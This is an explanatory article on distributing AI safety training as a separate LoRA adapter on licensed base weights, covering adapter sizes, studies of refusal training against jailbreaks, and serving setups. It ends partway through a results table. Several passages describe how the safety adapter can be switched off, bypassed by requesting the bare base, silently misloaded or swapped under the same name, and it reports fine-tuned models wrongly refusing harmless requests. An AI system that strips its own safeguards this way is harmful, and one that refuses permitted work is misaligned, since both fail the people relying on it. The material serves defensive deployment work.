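# Shipping AI alignment as a separate adapter on licensed base weights

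## What an alignment adapter is

An alignment adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large language model behaves. It does nothing on its own. When loaded on top of the model it was trained on, it can turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, make an existing assistant refuse certain requests, or both. The model and adapter can come from different companies under different licences, and an operator who has both files can run the model without the adapter.

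In a hypothetical example, Company A, the base licensor, owns a language model with 8 billion parameters and licenses it to others. Company B, the adapter publisher, trains and publishes an alignment adapter for that model. Company C, the deployer, loads the model and adapter together and sells a chatbot. A's model has the same dimensions as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so readers can check the calculations below against a real system.

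### Weights, pretraining and assistant training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in A's model) and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by several large matrices (grids of numbers). The entries in those matrices are the weights, also called parameters. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to improve those probabilities. The model has no separate rulebook or database, so anyone with the weights file and ordinary software to run it has the model.

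Training happens in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. A model learns grammar, facts about the world and much of its ability to write code in this stage, but it does not become an assistant. Fortune (2022) gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which might well respond to "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" with more prompts of the same sort. That is a reasonable continuation of the text, since such a line could easily appear in a list of similar exercises.

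The second stage, post-training, teaches the missing behaviour. Meta used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. In the first, the model practises next-token prediction on instructions paired with good answers. The second takes pairs of answers and shifts probability towards the better one. Safety training is also part of this stage. In its simplest form, developers add harmful requests to the training examples, with refusals as the correct answers.

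All of this works by changing weights. The tendency to refuse is therefore spread through the same matrices that hold grammar and facts, and developers usually ship it as part of a second complete model. Meta, for example, publishes Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as two models of equal size. An alignment adapter stores the weight changes separately from the base model.

### Low-rank adaptation

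The standard method for storing a change this way is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving every original matrix as it was and training a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is an original matrix with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀ and can be added to it. Whoever trains the adapter chooses the rank, r, to be far smaller than d or k, which cuts the number of trainable weights per matrix from d × k to r × (d + k). The constant α sets how strongly the addition counts. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, used α = 32 throughout its experiments, which doubles BA at rank 16.

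When a list of 4,096 numbers arrives at a matrix, W₀ multiplies it exactly as before. A also reduces the list to 16 numbers, B expands those 16 back to 4,096, and the result, scaled by α/r, is added to W₀'s output. Everything the adapter does at this matrix has to pass through those 16 numbers. BA can also be split into 16 pairs, each made of one row of A and one column of B. The row measures how much of some pattern the input contains, and the column is added to the output in proportion to that amount. The rank, 16 here, is the number of independent adjustments the adapter can make. An unrestricted change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could make 4,096 of them.

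Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a pretrained model requires only a low-rank change to its weights. On GPT-3, they found that rank 1 did about as well as rank 64 on two tasks, one of them turning questions into database queries, provided that they adapted at least two kinds of attention matrix. They did not expect such a low rank to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language other than the one used for pretraining. They did not test refusals, so their results don't show what rank alignment needs.

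B starts as all zeros, so on the first step of training the adapted model behaves exactly like the base. W₀ stays frozen partly to save memory. Training software normally keeps extra records for each weight it adjusts, and freezing nearly all of them cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. For separate delivery, it matters more that one unmodified base file can serve any number of adapters and that unloading an adapter restores the base exactly. However, the *LoRA* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used PEFT library warns that disabling the adapter does not restore the base's original output if an optional setting was used to train the model's bias terms (constants added after a multiplication) as well.

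An operator can keep A and B separate from the base while the model runs, or merge them by adding the update to W₀, which produces one ordinary model file. Hu and colleagues point out that even after merging, an operator can subtract BA to recover W₀ and then add a different B′A′. They described swapping customised models on the fly while the base stays in a machine's memory. According to Thinking Machines, the serving programs vLLM and SGLang can now hold many adapters at once and answer requests for different ones in the same batch. Adapters are therefore easy to switch, but an operator who can easily replace an adapter can just as easily leave it out. This matters little for an adapter that summarises text, but it is the central weakness of the arrangement when the adapter holds the safety training.

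### How large the file is

Each layer of A's model contains seven matrices. Four belong to attention, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and three belong to the feed-forward block that follows. At rank 16, the number of adapter parameters per layer is as follows.

| Matrix | Numbers in → out | Weights in W₀ | Weights in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
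| Key | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
| Value | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
| Attention output | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 → 4,096 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| One layer | | 218,103,808 | 1,310,720 |

The adapter has 41.9 million weights across 32 layers. Stored as 16-bit numbers, at two bytes each, they take up about 84 megabytes. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 8B at 8.03 billion parameters, or about 16 gigabytes in the same format. The adapter is therefore roughly 0.5% of the size of the base model.

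That percentage depends on choices B makes. The file size grows in proportion to the rank, so rank 256 would give a file of about 1.3 gigabytes. Hu and colleagues often adapted only the query and value matrices, which at their rank of 4 would take 3.4 megabytes for the same model. The example covers all seven matrices because Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters learned noticeably worse on Llama 3.1 8B, even when a higher rank gave them a similar number of weights. The count also leaves out the model's final output layer, as the "all-linear" setting in Hugging Face's library does. Including that layer would add another 2.1 million weights, so two publishers could accurately report different sizes for adapters of the same rank.

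### Adapter, weight delta and filter

People who negotiate over "the safety component" of a model may mean different things by it. One is a weight delta, which is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, computed this difference for Meta's Llama 2 base and chat models and called it the "alignment matrix", reasoning that it contains both the instruction tuning and the safety training. A delta is as large as the model, so A's would be 16 gigabytes. Some projects released their fine-tuned models in this form in 2023. A delta also has no limit on its rank. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) measured how full fine-tuning on refusals changed a model's weights and found fairly high-rank changes in most layers. Compressing a finished delta like that to rank 16 would probably lose a good deal of it. Training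 at rank 16 from the start is different because the optimization is restricted to solutions within that limit.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks the user's request before the main model receives it or the reply before the user sees it. It changes no weights. Meta released a filter, Llama Guard 3, alongside Llama 3. If C switches off its filter, the model produces the same text as before and more of it reaches the user, whereas removing the adapter changes the text the model produces. Neither makes the other redundant. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring to limit the damage when any single one fails.

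Some designs fall in between. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) proposes small modules that sit beside the model and read its activations. They can act as a guardrail, or blend their predictions with the base's in adjustable proportions. The paper fairly criticizes LoRA for entangling safety with the base's computation. An alignment adapter is a separate file, but once loaded it takes part in every layer, and C cannot tell what it contributed to a reply without also running the base alone.

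The word "adapter" may cause confusion because its meaning has widened. In 2021 it usually meant extra layers inserted into a model, and Hu and colleagues presented LoRA as an alternative to those. Inserted layers slow a model down because they have to run one after another. In Hu and colleagues' test on a medium-sized GPT-2, handling one short input took 19.8 milliseconds with merged LoRA weights and 23.9 or 25.8 with two designs of inserted layers. Hugging Face and Apple now routinely call LoRA files adapters in their documentation.

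### Two kinds of base

If someone removes the adapter, the behavior that remains depends on how A trained the base. A pretrained-only base has had no assistant training, so B's adapter has to supply all of the assistant behavior, including answering at all, keeping to the form of a conversation, and declining some requests. Without the adapter, C has a text predictor that responds to a question about the moon landing with more questions. A patient user can still get at the knowledge from pretraining, but the product has visibly stopped working.

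An instruct model is already an assistant, so B's adapter adjusts something that works, perhaps by adding refusals that C's market requires. Removing the adapter leaves A's assistant with whatever safety training A gave it. That training may be an adequate fallback or very limited, because assistant training doesn't always include safety training. The work on disentangled safety adapters used Zephyr-7B for its alignment experiments because that model follows instructions well and has had no explicit safety training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* similarly starts with models that already reason well and need refusals added without harming their reasoning.

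A base like Zephyr, a capable assistant with no safety training, is arguably the most dangerous kind for C. If the adapter fails to load, the model still answers ordinary requests well and only the refusals are missing, so C may not notice. On a pretrained-only base, the same failure makes the chatbot ramble, and users soon complain. "The model falls back to the base" can describe either event, so B needs to specify the kind of base in its documentation, as well as the model.

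### Why keep the files apart

The most obvious reason to ship alignment as an adapter is size. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes as one base plus a hundred adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as complete models. At C's scale, ten products on A's base need about 17 gigabytes instead of 160. Those products can also differ in what they refuse. A homework helper for children and a tool for security analysts can share the same 16-gigabyte base and load different adapters. When B finds a kind of harmful request that the model fails to refuse, it can retrain the adapter and send out an 84-megabyte update without replacing A's file.

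Ownership matters at least as much. An adapter file contains none of the base's weights. Thinking Machines' training service, for instance, exports an adapter as two files, one for settings and one for the LoRA matrices. B can therefore publish its work without handing out A's model, and A can license the same base to B's competitors. But Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* notes that loading the adapter also requires the original model, so B depends on a model it does not control.

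Apple has done this at scale, though more for task skills than for alignment. Under its *Foundation Models adapter training* programme, outside developers trained LoRA adapters of about 160 megabytes each for the language model built into Apple's devices. Apple suggested adapters for apps that need the model to follow a particular style, format or policy, and told developers to test them for safety. Developers needed Apple's permission to deploy an adapter in an app, and had to train a new one for each version of the base model. In June 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum, in a thread titled *Adapter Training Toolkit*, when the tools for the next operating system would appear. The developer was told that Apple no longer supported adapters as of version 27, which meant that developers who had put a policy into an adapter had to implement it another way.

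## Training the adapter: how much alignment fits in a low-rank update

Before B can sell an alignment adapter, it has to know how much of the behaviour it wants will fit in one, which depends on what A's base can already do. There is good evidence that a small adapter can teach an instruct model to refuse more harmful requests. There is weaker evidence that an adapter can turn a pretrained-only base into a complete and safe assistant, and much of it comes from experiments that measured something else.

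### Teaching an instruct model to refuse

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained each of three instruct models on about 4,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, paired with safe replies generated by GPT-4. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, using both supervised fine-tuning on the safe replies (refusal training) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which paired each safe reply with a harmful one. For full fine-tuning, they also tried mixing in 12,000 general-purpose examples, the usual way to protect a model's other abilities. They trained the LoRA adapters only on safety examples.

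The table gives two of the reported measures, both in percent. Attack success is the share of prompts in the WildJailbreak test set that drew an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and a higher score is better.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks | Qwen: maths | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks | Llama: maths | Mistral-7B: attacks | Mistral: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
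| None (original instruct model) | 40.05 | 71.2 | 18.30 | 45.8 | 56.70 | 10.0 |
| Refusal, full, safety data only | 0.05 | 60.4 | 0.05 | 32.6 | 0.00 | 0.4 |
| Refusal, full, mixed data | 16.25 | 61.4 | 15.30 | 42.0 | 29.35 | 14.4 |
| Refusal, LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 70.2 | 0.45 | 45.6 | 7.15 | 12.6 |
| DPO, full, safety data only | 15.95 | 66.4 | 6.45 | 45.8 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 29.95 | 69.2 | 21.15 | 47.4 | 37.20 | 11.4 |
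| DPO, LoRA, safety data only | 29.40 | 71.6 | 11.15 | 46.2 | 40.00 | 11.8 |

On Qwen, LoRA refusal training cut attack success from 40.05% to 7.80% and lowered the mathematics score by one point. Full fine-tuning on the same examples stopped nearly every attack but lowered the mathematics score by almost 11 points. Mixing in general data recovered only one of those points and raised attack success to 16.25%, so on this model the LoRA adapter beat the mixture on both measures. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same dimensions as A's model, LoRA cut attack success to 0.45% and barely changed the mathematics score.

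The damage from full fine-tuning was sometimes much worse than the mathematics scores suggest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, full refusal training took Llama from 54.48% to 9.34%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the fully fine-tuned models frequently refused harmless instructions. The LoRA version scored 53.49%, which is reassuring, but the main comparison includes no direct count of wrongly refused harmless requests, which C's customers would notice first.

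DPO was gentler than refusal training but less effective. With LoRA, DPO left the success rate of attacks on Qwen at 29.40%, and full DPO with general data added left Llama slightly easier to attack than it was before training. Part of the difference may come from training length, since full DPO made one pass through the data and full refusal training made three.

Mistral lost more ability than the other two models. Its mathematics score started too low to be informative, but LoRA refusal training cut its MMLU score by 6% and its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, by 5%. Qwen and Llama lost less than 2% on every general test. B therefore can't assume that a recipe that did little damage to one company's base will do as little to another's.

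Mou and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where attack success fell from 29.55% to 6.10% and the mathematics score fell from 74.8% to 71.0%. In another test, they imitated how a publisher would maintain a product by dividing the 15 kinds of jailbreak in their training data into three groups and adding one group per round. Llama's attack success fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point. With full DPO over the same rounds, attack success fell to 8.65% and the MMLU score fell by almost ten points. However, the attacks came from a fixed list, and real attackers would change their prompts in response to each patch.

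All of these were instruct models that already refused some harmful requests. The adapter strengthened that behaviour, so the result shows that a safety patch fits in a low-rank update, but not that the rest of alignment does.

### Why other abilities survive

Mou and colleagues explain the result with geometry. Singular value decomposition rewrites any weight matrix as USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input patterns that the matrix responds to, all at right angles to one another. S holds the strength of each response, and the columns of U are what the matrix outputs for each pattern. Now suppose that the adapter's update, ΔW, responds only to patterns at right angles to those of the original matrix, W₀. An input x then splits into a part x₀ that W₀ responds to and a part x_Δ that the update responds to. The cross terms W₀x_Δ and ΔWx₀ are close to zero, which leaves

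(W₀ + ΔW)x ≈ W₀x₀ + ΔWx_Δ

A mathematics question made up mostly of x₀ would pass through the matrix as it did before, and a jailbreak with a large x_Δ would trigger the new behaviour.

To test this, they measured how much the eight strongest input patterns of each update overlapped with those of the original matrix, from 0 for patterns at right angles to 1 for identical ones. The largest overlaps were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's updates were bigger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, so a smaller change can't explain why LoRA preserved ability better. They also recorded the model's internal activations on 400 instructions. LoRA refusal training shifted the activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless instructions, and more on jailbreaks.

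The activation measurements are stronger evidence because they are taken on real inputs. The overlap figures are harder to interpret. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can respond to 4,096 independent patterns, so an update that avoids the top eight may still overlap with many of the others. Chance would also produce low overlap. If the update's eight patterns were random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlaps anywhere in the model would be around 0.06. LoRA training starts with random numbers in A, so an adapter that has changed little from its starting point would score low whatever it had learned. However, adapters that Mou and colleagues trained on 4,000 finance or coding examples overlapped more with the original matrices and did more harm to general ability, a difference that chance alone would not explain.

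Other researchers have found weaker versions of the effect, or none. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* measured overlap in four ways and found it lower for LoRA than for full fine-tuning in most modules, but sometimes only slightly. The researchers also tried to force the update away from the base's main directions. Adding a penalty during training made little difference. Removing the overlapping part after training lowered the safety score until they scaled up what was left, which suggests that the overlapping part had contributed to safety. After scaling, the model did a little better on three reasoning and coding tests and a little worse on a fourth.

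Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether any set of directions in the weights is specific to safety. They identified the main directions in the weight deltas of five aligned Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. Keeping these directions increased mathematical skill and harmfulness more than keeping random ones did. Removing them from an update trained on a mixture of both kinds of data reduced harmfulness and mathematical skill together. The researchers concluded that the directions matter for learning in general and are not specific to safety.

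These findings are consistent with the results on attack success and mathematics, since an adapter can leave most abilities intact without occupying a region reserved for safety. But they mean B can't certify an adapter as harmless to the base by measuring angles between matrices. B has to test the combined model on the tasks C cares about.

### Reasoning models, and a case where LoRA failed

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are a harder case because safety training tends to damage their reasoning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* tested three of them, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, training each on plain harmful questions paired with refusals. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their scores in mathematics, science and coding close to the originals. The researchers compared copies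 of the models saved after every pass through the data, which answers the objection that full fine-tuning might have done as well if it had stopped sooner.

Another unanswered objection is that the experiments used the same learning rate, the size of each training step, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning. A shared rate that suits LoRA is therefore likely to be too high for full fine-tuning, and too high a rate makes a model forget. Mou and colleagues kept a tenfold ratio, so theirs is the fairer comparison. The reasoning experiments also left out jailbreaks, on the grounds that these usually need other defences.

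The paper offers a theory of when LoRA should work. It treats the ability to be preserved and the behaviour to be added as two linear maps, and describes each by its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions over which the map is spread out. If the adapter's rank r is well below the intrinsic dimension of the new behaviour, the adapter can't learn it. If r exceeds the rank the behaviour needs by some amount Δ, the spare capacity damages the old ability, but by no more than about

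C × Δ / (intrinsic dimension of the old ability)

where C is the error of a model that has learned nothing. A complex ability can absorb some excess rank, and a simple one can't. In simulations with an old ability of intrinsic dimension 1.2, no rank preserved it while also fitting the new task. At 15.5, only a narrow range of ranks did, and at 118.5 a wide range did.

The theory implies that LoRA should do worse when the ability at stake is simpler than reasoning. To check, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse and measured how well it still followed instructions. LoRA no longer balanced the two well. This conflicts with the results on larger instruct models, and neither paper resolves the conflict. The model in the failed case was much smaller, and its usefulness was tested differently. The successful cases measured mathematics and coding, which may be closer to the complex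 abilities for which the theory predicts better results. The larger models are the better guide for an 8-billion-parameter base, but B should be more cautious if A also offers a small version for phones.

### From refusals to a whole assistant

Refusing is only a small part of what an assistant does. To test how much more LoRA can learn, Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Tulu 3, a large instruction-following dataset, and on a subset of a reasoning dataset. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, and the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. The company attributes this to the adapters running out of capacity.

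Thinking Machines cites an estimate that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts the information in training text at around 1 bit per token. By this rough calculation, B's rank-16 adapter, which has 41.9 million weights, could memorise about 84 million tokens. A set of 4,000 refusals averaging 300 tokens each would total 1.2 million tokens, which would fit even at rank 1. A million assistant replies of 500 tokens each would total 500 million tokens and need a rank of about 95. These estimates of the required rank are upper limits, because learning a general behaviour takes less capacity than memorising every example.

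Experiments on particular tasks agree with the general picture. Baseten (2025), a model-hosting company, trained adapters to write clinical notes. Adapters of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, while those of rank 8 and above kept up. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of Llama 2 7B by Biderman and colleagues, in which ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning on instruction data and rank 256 matched it. In continued pretraining, even rank 256 fell short. Adapters are thus poorly suited to holding large amounts of new knowledge, but an assistant's manner may well fit in one.

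Another approach is to measure how much of an existing instruct model's training a low-rank update could hold. In *RE-Adapt*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) compressed the weight deltas of three instruct models. In the three Llama 3 layers they plotted, rank 128 captured more than half of the variation. They then kept just enough of every matrix to capture half of its variation and added the result back to the pretrained model, along with a separate adapter trained on news articles. The compressed version did about as well at answering questions as the uncompressed one.

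The compressed delta for Llama 3 still had 19% as many parameters as the model. At that ratio, the delta for A's base would be a file of about 3 gigabytes, more than 35 times the size of B's rank-16 adapter. The test covered only question answering, so nobody knows whether the discarded half of the variation was needed for refusals.

The best evidence on pretrained-only bases comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. They trained the pretrained versions of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 11,532 conversations in which a model had stayed safe under attack, with some general instruction data mixed in. Another language model judged 62.0% of the Llama base's answers safe before training. Ordinary LoRA at rank 16 raised this to 92.0% and full fine-tuning to 92.8%, while Meta's instruct model scored 97.8%.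 LoRA also kept far more general ability, with an average score of 0.652 against 0.339 for full fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing the adapter's initial weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of simpler features, to find features that differ between safe and unsafe answers. They then set the initial columns of B to those features' directions instead of zeros. With this initialization, the Llama adapter reached 99.2%. They argue that ordinary LoRA falls short because the directions involved in safety overlap with those of unrelated concepts.

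But their tests of general ability were multiple-choice questions. A model can do well on those without being able to hold a useful conversation, so the experiment shows that an adapter can add refusals to a raw base model, but not that it can turn one into a whole assistant. Results on ordinary tasks have the same limitation. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained three models that had never had instruction tuning on 17 tasks. Rank-8 adapters scored 0.743 on average, compared with 0.707 for full fine-tuning and 0.592 for the untouched models. That is a good result for LoRA, but it measures skill at known tasks.

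The evidence on agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, is also about competence. *SRPO* (2026) proposes a training method for long reasoning problems and for agents, and tests the agents on a simulated shopping site. On a mathematics contest, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after large-scale supervised training. None of the experiments described here trained an agent to refuse a harmful action partway through a task. If C's chatbot is going to use tools, B will have to test this kind of training itself.

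### What the publisher has to choose

B must first choose the rank. A low rank is enough to add refusals to an instruct model. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* found that rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning on the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Mou and colleagues used rank 8 as their default and found that very high ranks weakened the safety gain, while very low ones reduced ability slightly more. Their 14-billion-parameter model did best at rank 16. A rank from 8 to 16 is a sensible start for A's base. If the base is pretrained-only and the adapter must supply all of the assistant's behavior, the capacity results suggest a rank nearer 64 or 256, and B has to accept a file of several hundred megabytes or more.

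B must also decide which matrices to adapt and in which layers. Adapting all seven matrices in every layer is the safe choice for assistant training. Thinking Machines found that adapting only the feed-forward matrices worked about as well, so if B wants a smaller file, it should drop the attention matrices first. A refusal patch can adapt much less of the model. On the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, adapting one feed-forward matrix (the "up" matrix) in the middle 16 layers often worked as well as adapting it in all 48. The equivalent rank-1 adapter for A's model would have about 295,000 weights and take up 0.6 megabytes. Wang and colleagues also found that adapting fewer layers could be better. On the smaller Gemma model, their method made 96.8% of answers safe when applied to four chosen layers and 92.4% when applied to all 26.

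The choice of training data depends on the base. On an instruct model, safety examples alone can work with LoRA, so B doesn't have to search for the right mixture of safety and general data, which can take many training runs. In preliminary tests with full fine-tuning, Mou and colleagues found that every general dataset they added involved a tradeoff between safety and ability, and that the balance changed with both the dataset and its share of the total. A pretrained-only base needs ordinary conversations as well as safety examples. In either case, B should run the safety tests on the base alone before attributing refusals to the adapter. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) generates adapters on demand for whichever safety policies a customer selects. When the researchers switched off a policy on a small reasoning model, the model sometimes kept refusing requests in that category because of its earlier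 training.

Of the three training methods, supervised refusal training has the best direct evidence and needs only prompts and good replies. DPO suits a publisher who mainly wants to protect an assistant's existing style and can accept a smaller safety gain. Reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's own answers, needs very little adapter capacity. Thinking Machines reasons that an answer thousands of tokens long may yield only a single score, or about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each would therefore supply about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 3 million parameters. In the company's experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

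Those rewards were for correct answers to mathematics problems, which a program can check. Safety rewards are harder to define, and a model that refuses everything would score well on a poorly designed one. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a study closer to alignment, in which the reward came from human preferences and LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. According to *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is still largely unknown how these two kinds of training differ inside the adapter.

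Whatever the method, B shouldn't reuse settings from full fine-tuning. The learning rate should be about ten times higher, or around fifteen times higher for runs of fewer than 100 steps. Batches, the groups of examples the model processes before each update, should stay small, because Thinking Machines found that LoRA's performance drops more than full fine-tuning's as batches grow, and that raising the rank doesn't help. If the adapter still harms a skill C depends on, B can add protection for that skill. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses small reference datasets to work out which weight changes would affect each ability, such as reasoning or coding, and keeps the safety updates at right angles to those changes. B can choose and test the abilities it protects this way, whereas with ordinary LoRA the angle depends on chance and training.

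## Packaging the adapter and recording which one ran

After B trains the adapter, C chooses how to combine it with A's base. C can load it when the server starts, let each request select it, vary its strength from one prompt to the next, or merge it into the base and run a single file. The choice determines who can turn the alignment off and whether anyone would notice if it were turned off by accident.

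### Loading the adapter at start-up

In the simplest arrangement, the two files stay separate on disk and C's program combines them as it starts. With Hugging Face's PEFT library, the program loads the base and then attaches the trained adapter, and every later prompt goes through both. Anyone who can edit the start-up script or run code inside the program controls the alignment. Hugging Face's *Models* reference page documents `disable_adapter`, which runs the base without the adapter for a chosen block of code. The company's main model library can also switch and delete adapters directly, according to its *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide.

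A missing file is easy to notice. The serving program vLLM, for example, raises an error at start-up if any adapter on its list fails to load. Failures are harder to notice when the program starts normally. Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* page warns that people commonly try to load a trained adapter with `get_peft_model()`, which is meant for starting a new one. An untrained adapter has no effect, so C's server would report no error and answer exactly as the base does. PEFT's status report, which lists a model's adapters and shows which are active, wouldn't reveal the mistake. In Hugging Face's example, it describes a new, untrained adapter as enabled and active.

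Updates can go wrong in a similar way. When C loads another adapter into a running model, PEFT leaves it inactive until C selects it by name. If C loads B's corrected version and forgets that step, the old version keeps running. An older version of PEFT may also reject a settings file that B created with a newer version. Hugging Face suggests deleting the unfamiliar setting if C can't upgrade. That usually works, but it gives wrong results if the setting wasn't at its default value.

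Red Hat, which sells a packaged version of these tools, had a failure of this kind in one of its products. According to its bug report *vllm Inference is broken in SDG Downstream Agentic Pipeline*, vLLM 0.7 began rejecting the product's adapters because the product used them in an unsupported way. The same problem had affected the adapters' classification accuracy in older versions, which raised no error. Those adapters had nothing to do with refusals, but a similar fault in B's adapter could weaken its refusals without raising an error.

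C can catch most of these faults by running a few fixed prompts at every startup, once with the adapter and once without it, and comparing the next-token probabilities. If the probabilities are identical, the adapter is having no effect. If they differ, some adapter is active, and C can check that it is the right one by comparing its outputs with reference outputs from B.

### Letting each request choose

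vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* guide shows how to select an adapter for each request when a server holds several. C starts the server with adapters enabled and gives each one a name. The server then lists the base and the adapters together as available models, and each request names the one to use.

A server set up this way still answers requests for the bare base, which vLLM processes in parallel with requests for adapters. Anyscale, which sells a serving platform, similarly tells its customers that an ordinary call reaches the base and that a request must name the adapter to use it. Whoever writes the request therefore decides whether the alignment adapter runs. If C's customers can reach the server directly, they can ask for the base by name. If only C's own code can reach it, a developer who leaves the base's name in a settings file will bypass the adapter without seeing an error.

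A misspelled adapter name is safer, because vLLM returns a "not found" error instead of falling back to the base. A missing name may not be safer, because one of vLLM's checks accepts a request with no model name, so C should test what such a request returns. The best protection is a small gateway in front of the server that writes the adapter's name into every request and rejects any other name. C then regains control over which model runs, provided that nobody can reach the server except through the gateway.

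vLLM can apply an adapter automatically in one situation. Some models need a particular adapter whenever a prompt contains audio or images, and the operator can register it as the default for that kind of input. But vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt. If a prompt contains two kinds of input, each with its own default, vLLM applies neither. An operator who relied on this feature for safety could lose the protection on exactly those prompts.

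Operators can also change adapters while the server is running. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* page explains that its serving software can load and unload them without restarting its worker processes, which would let C install B's patches within minutes. vLLM can do this too, but the feature is off by default, and the documentation warns against using it in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. Anyone who can reach the loading command can remove the alignment adapter or replace it with a different file under the same name. After a replacement, requests still succeed and the adapter's name in the logs stays the same.

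vLLM lets an operator improve performance by restricting adapters to certain matrices, but this can weaken the alignment. One of vLLM's examples keeps only the attention output matrix. With B's rank-16 adapter, that setting would apply 131,072 of the 1,310,720 adapter weights in each layer, or 10%.

### Scaling the strength with a gate

C doesn't have to choose between all of the adapter and none of it. It can multiply the update by a number g:

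W = W₀ + g(α/r)BA

The multiplier g scales the adapter, so g = 1 gives full strength and g = 0 gives the base model. Hugging Face's *Helper methods* page documents a function that applies a multiplier temporarily, then restores the original strength. The page warns that restoring the strength can take a moment on Apple's graphics hardware, so a request that arrives too soon might run at the wrong strength.

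*CLEAR* (2026) sets g automatically for each prompt. The model first processes the prompt with the adapter off. A small network, the gate, takes the model's activations from three layers and produces a score between 0 and 1, which the model then uses as g in every adapted matrix, for the prompt and the whole answer. The researchers trained the gate on about 262,000 prompts. Roughly half were harmful, and the rest included harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. They trained the adapter only on harmful prompts with safe replies and relied on the gate to keep it from interfering with ordinary requests.

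The table compares CLEAR with full fine-tuning and with an ordinary LoRA adapter that is always on. All figures are percentages. "Attacks" is the success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. "Wrong refusals" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused. "Maths" is the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: attacks | Llama: wrong refusals | Llama: maths | Gemma 2 2B: attacks | Gemma: wrong refusals | Gemma: maths |
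|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 32.25 | 2.80 | 75.06 | 9.50 | 4.80 | 46.47 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 10.80 | 66.34 | 0.00 | 5.20 | 38.06 |
| LoRA, always on | 0.00 | 6.40 | 66.72 | 1.00 | 4.40 | 38.21 |
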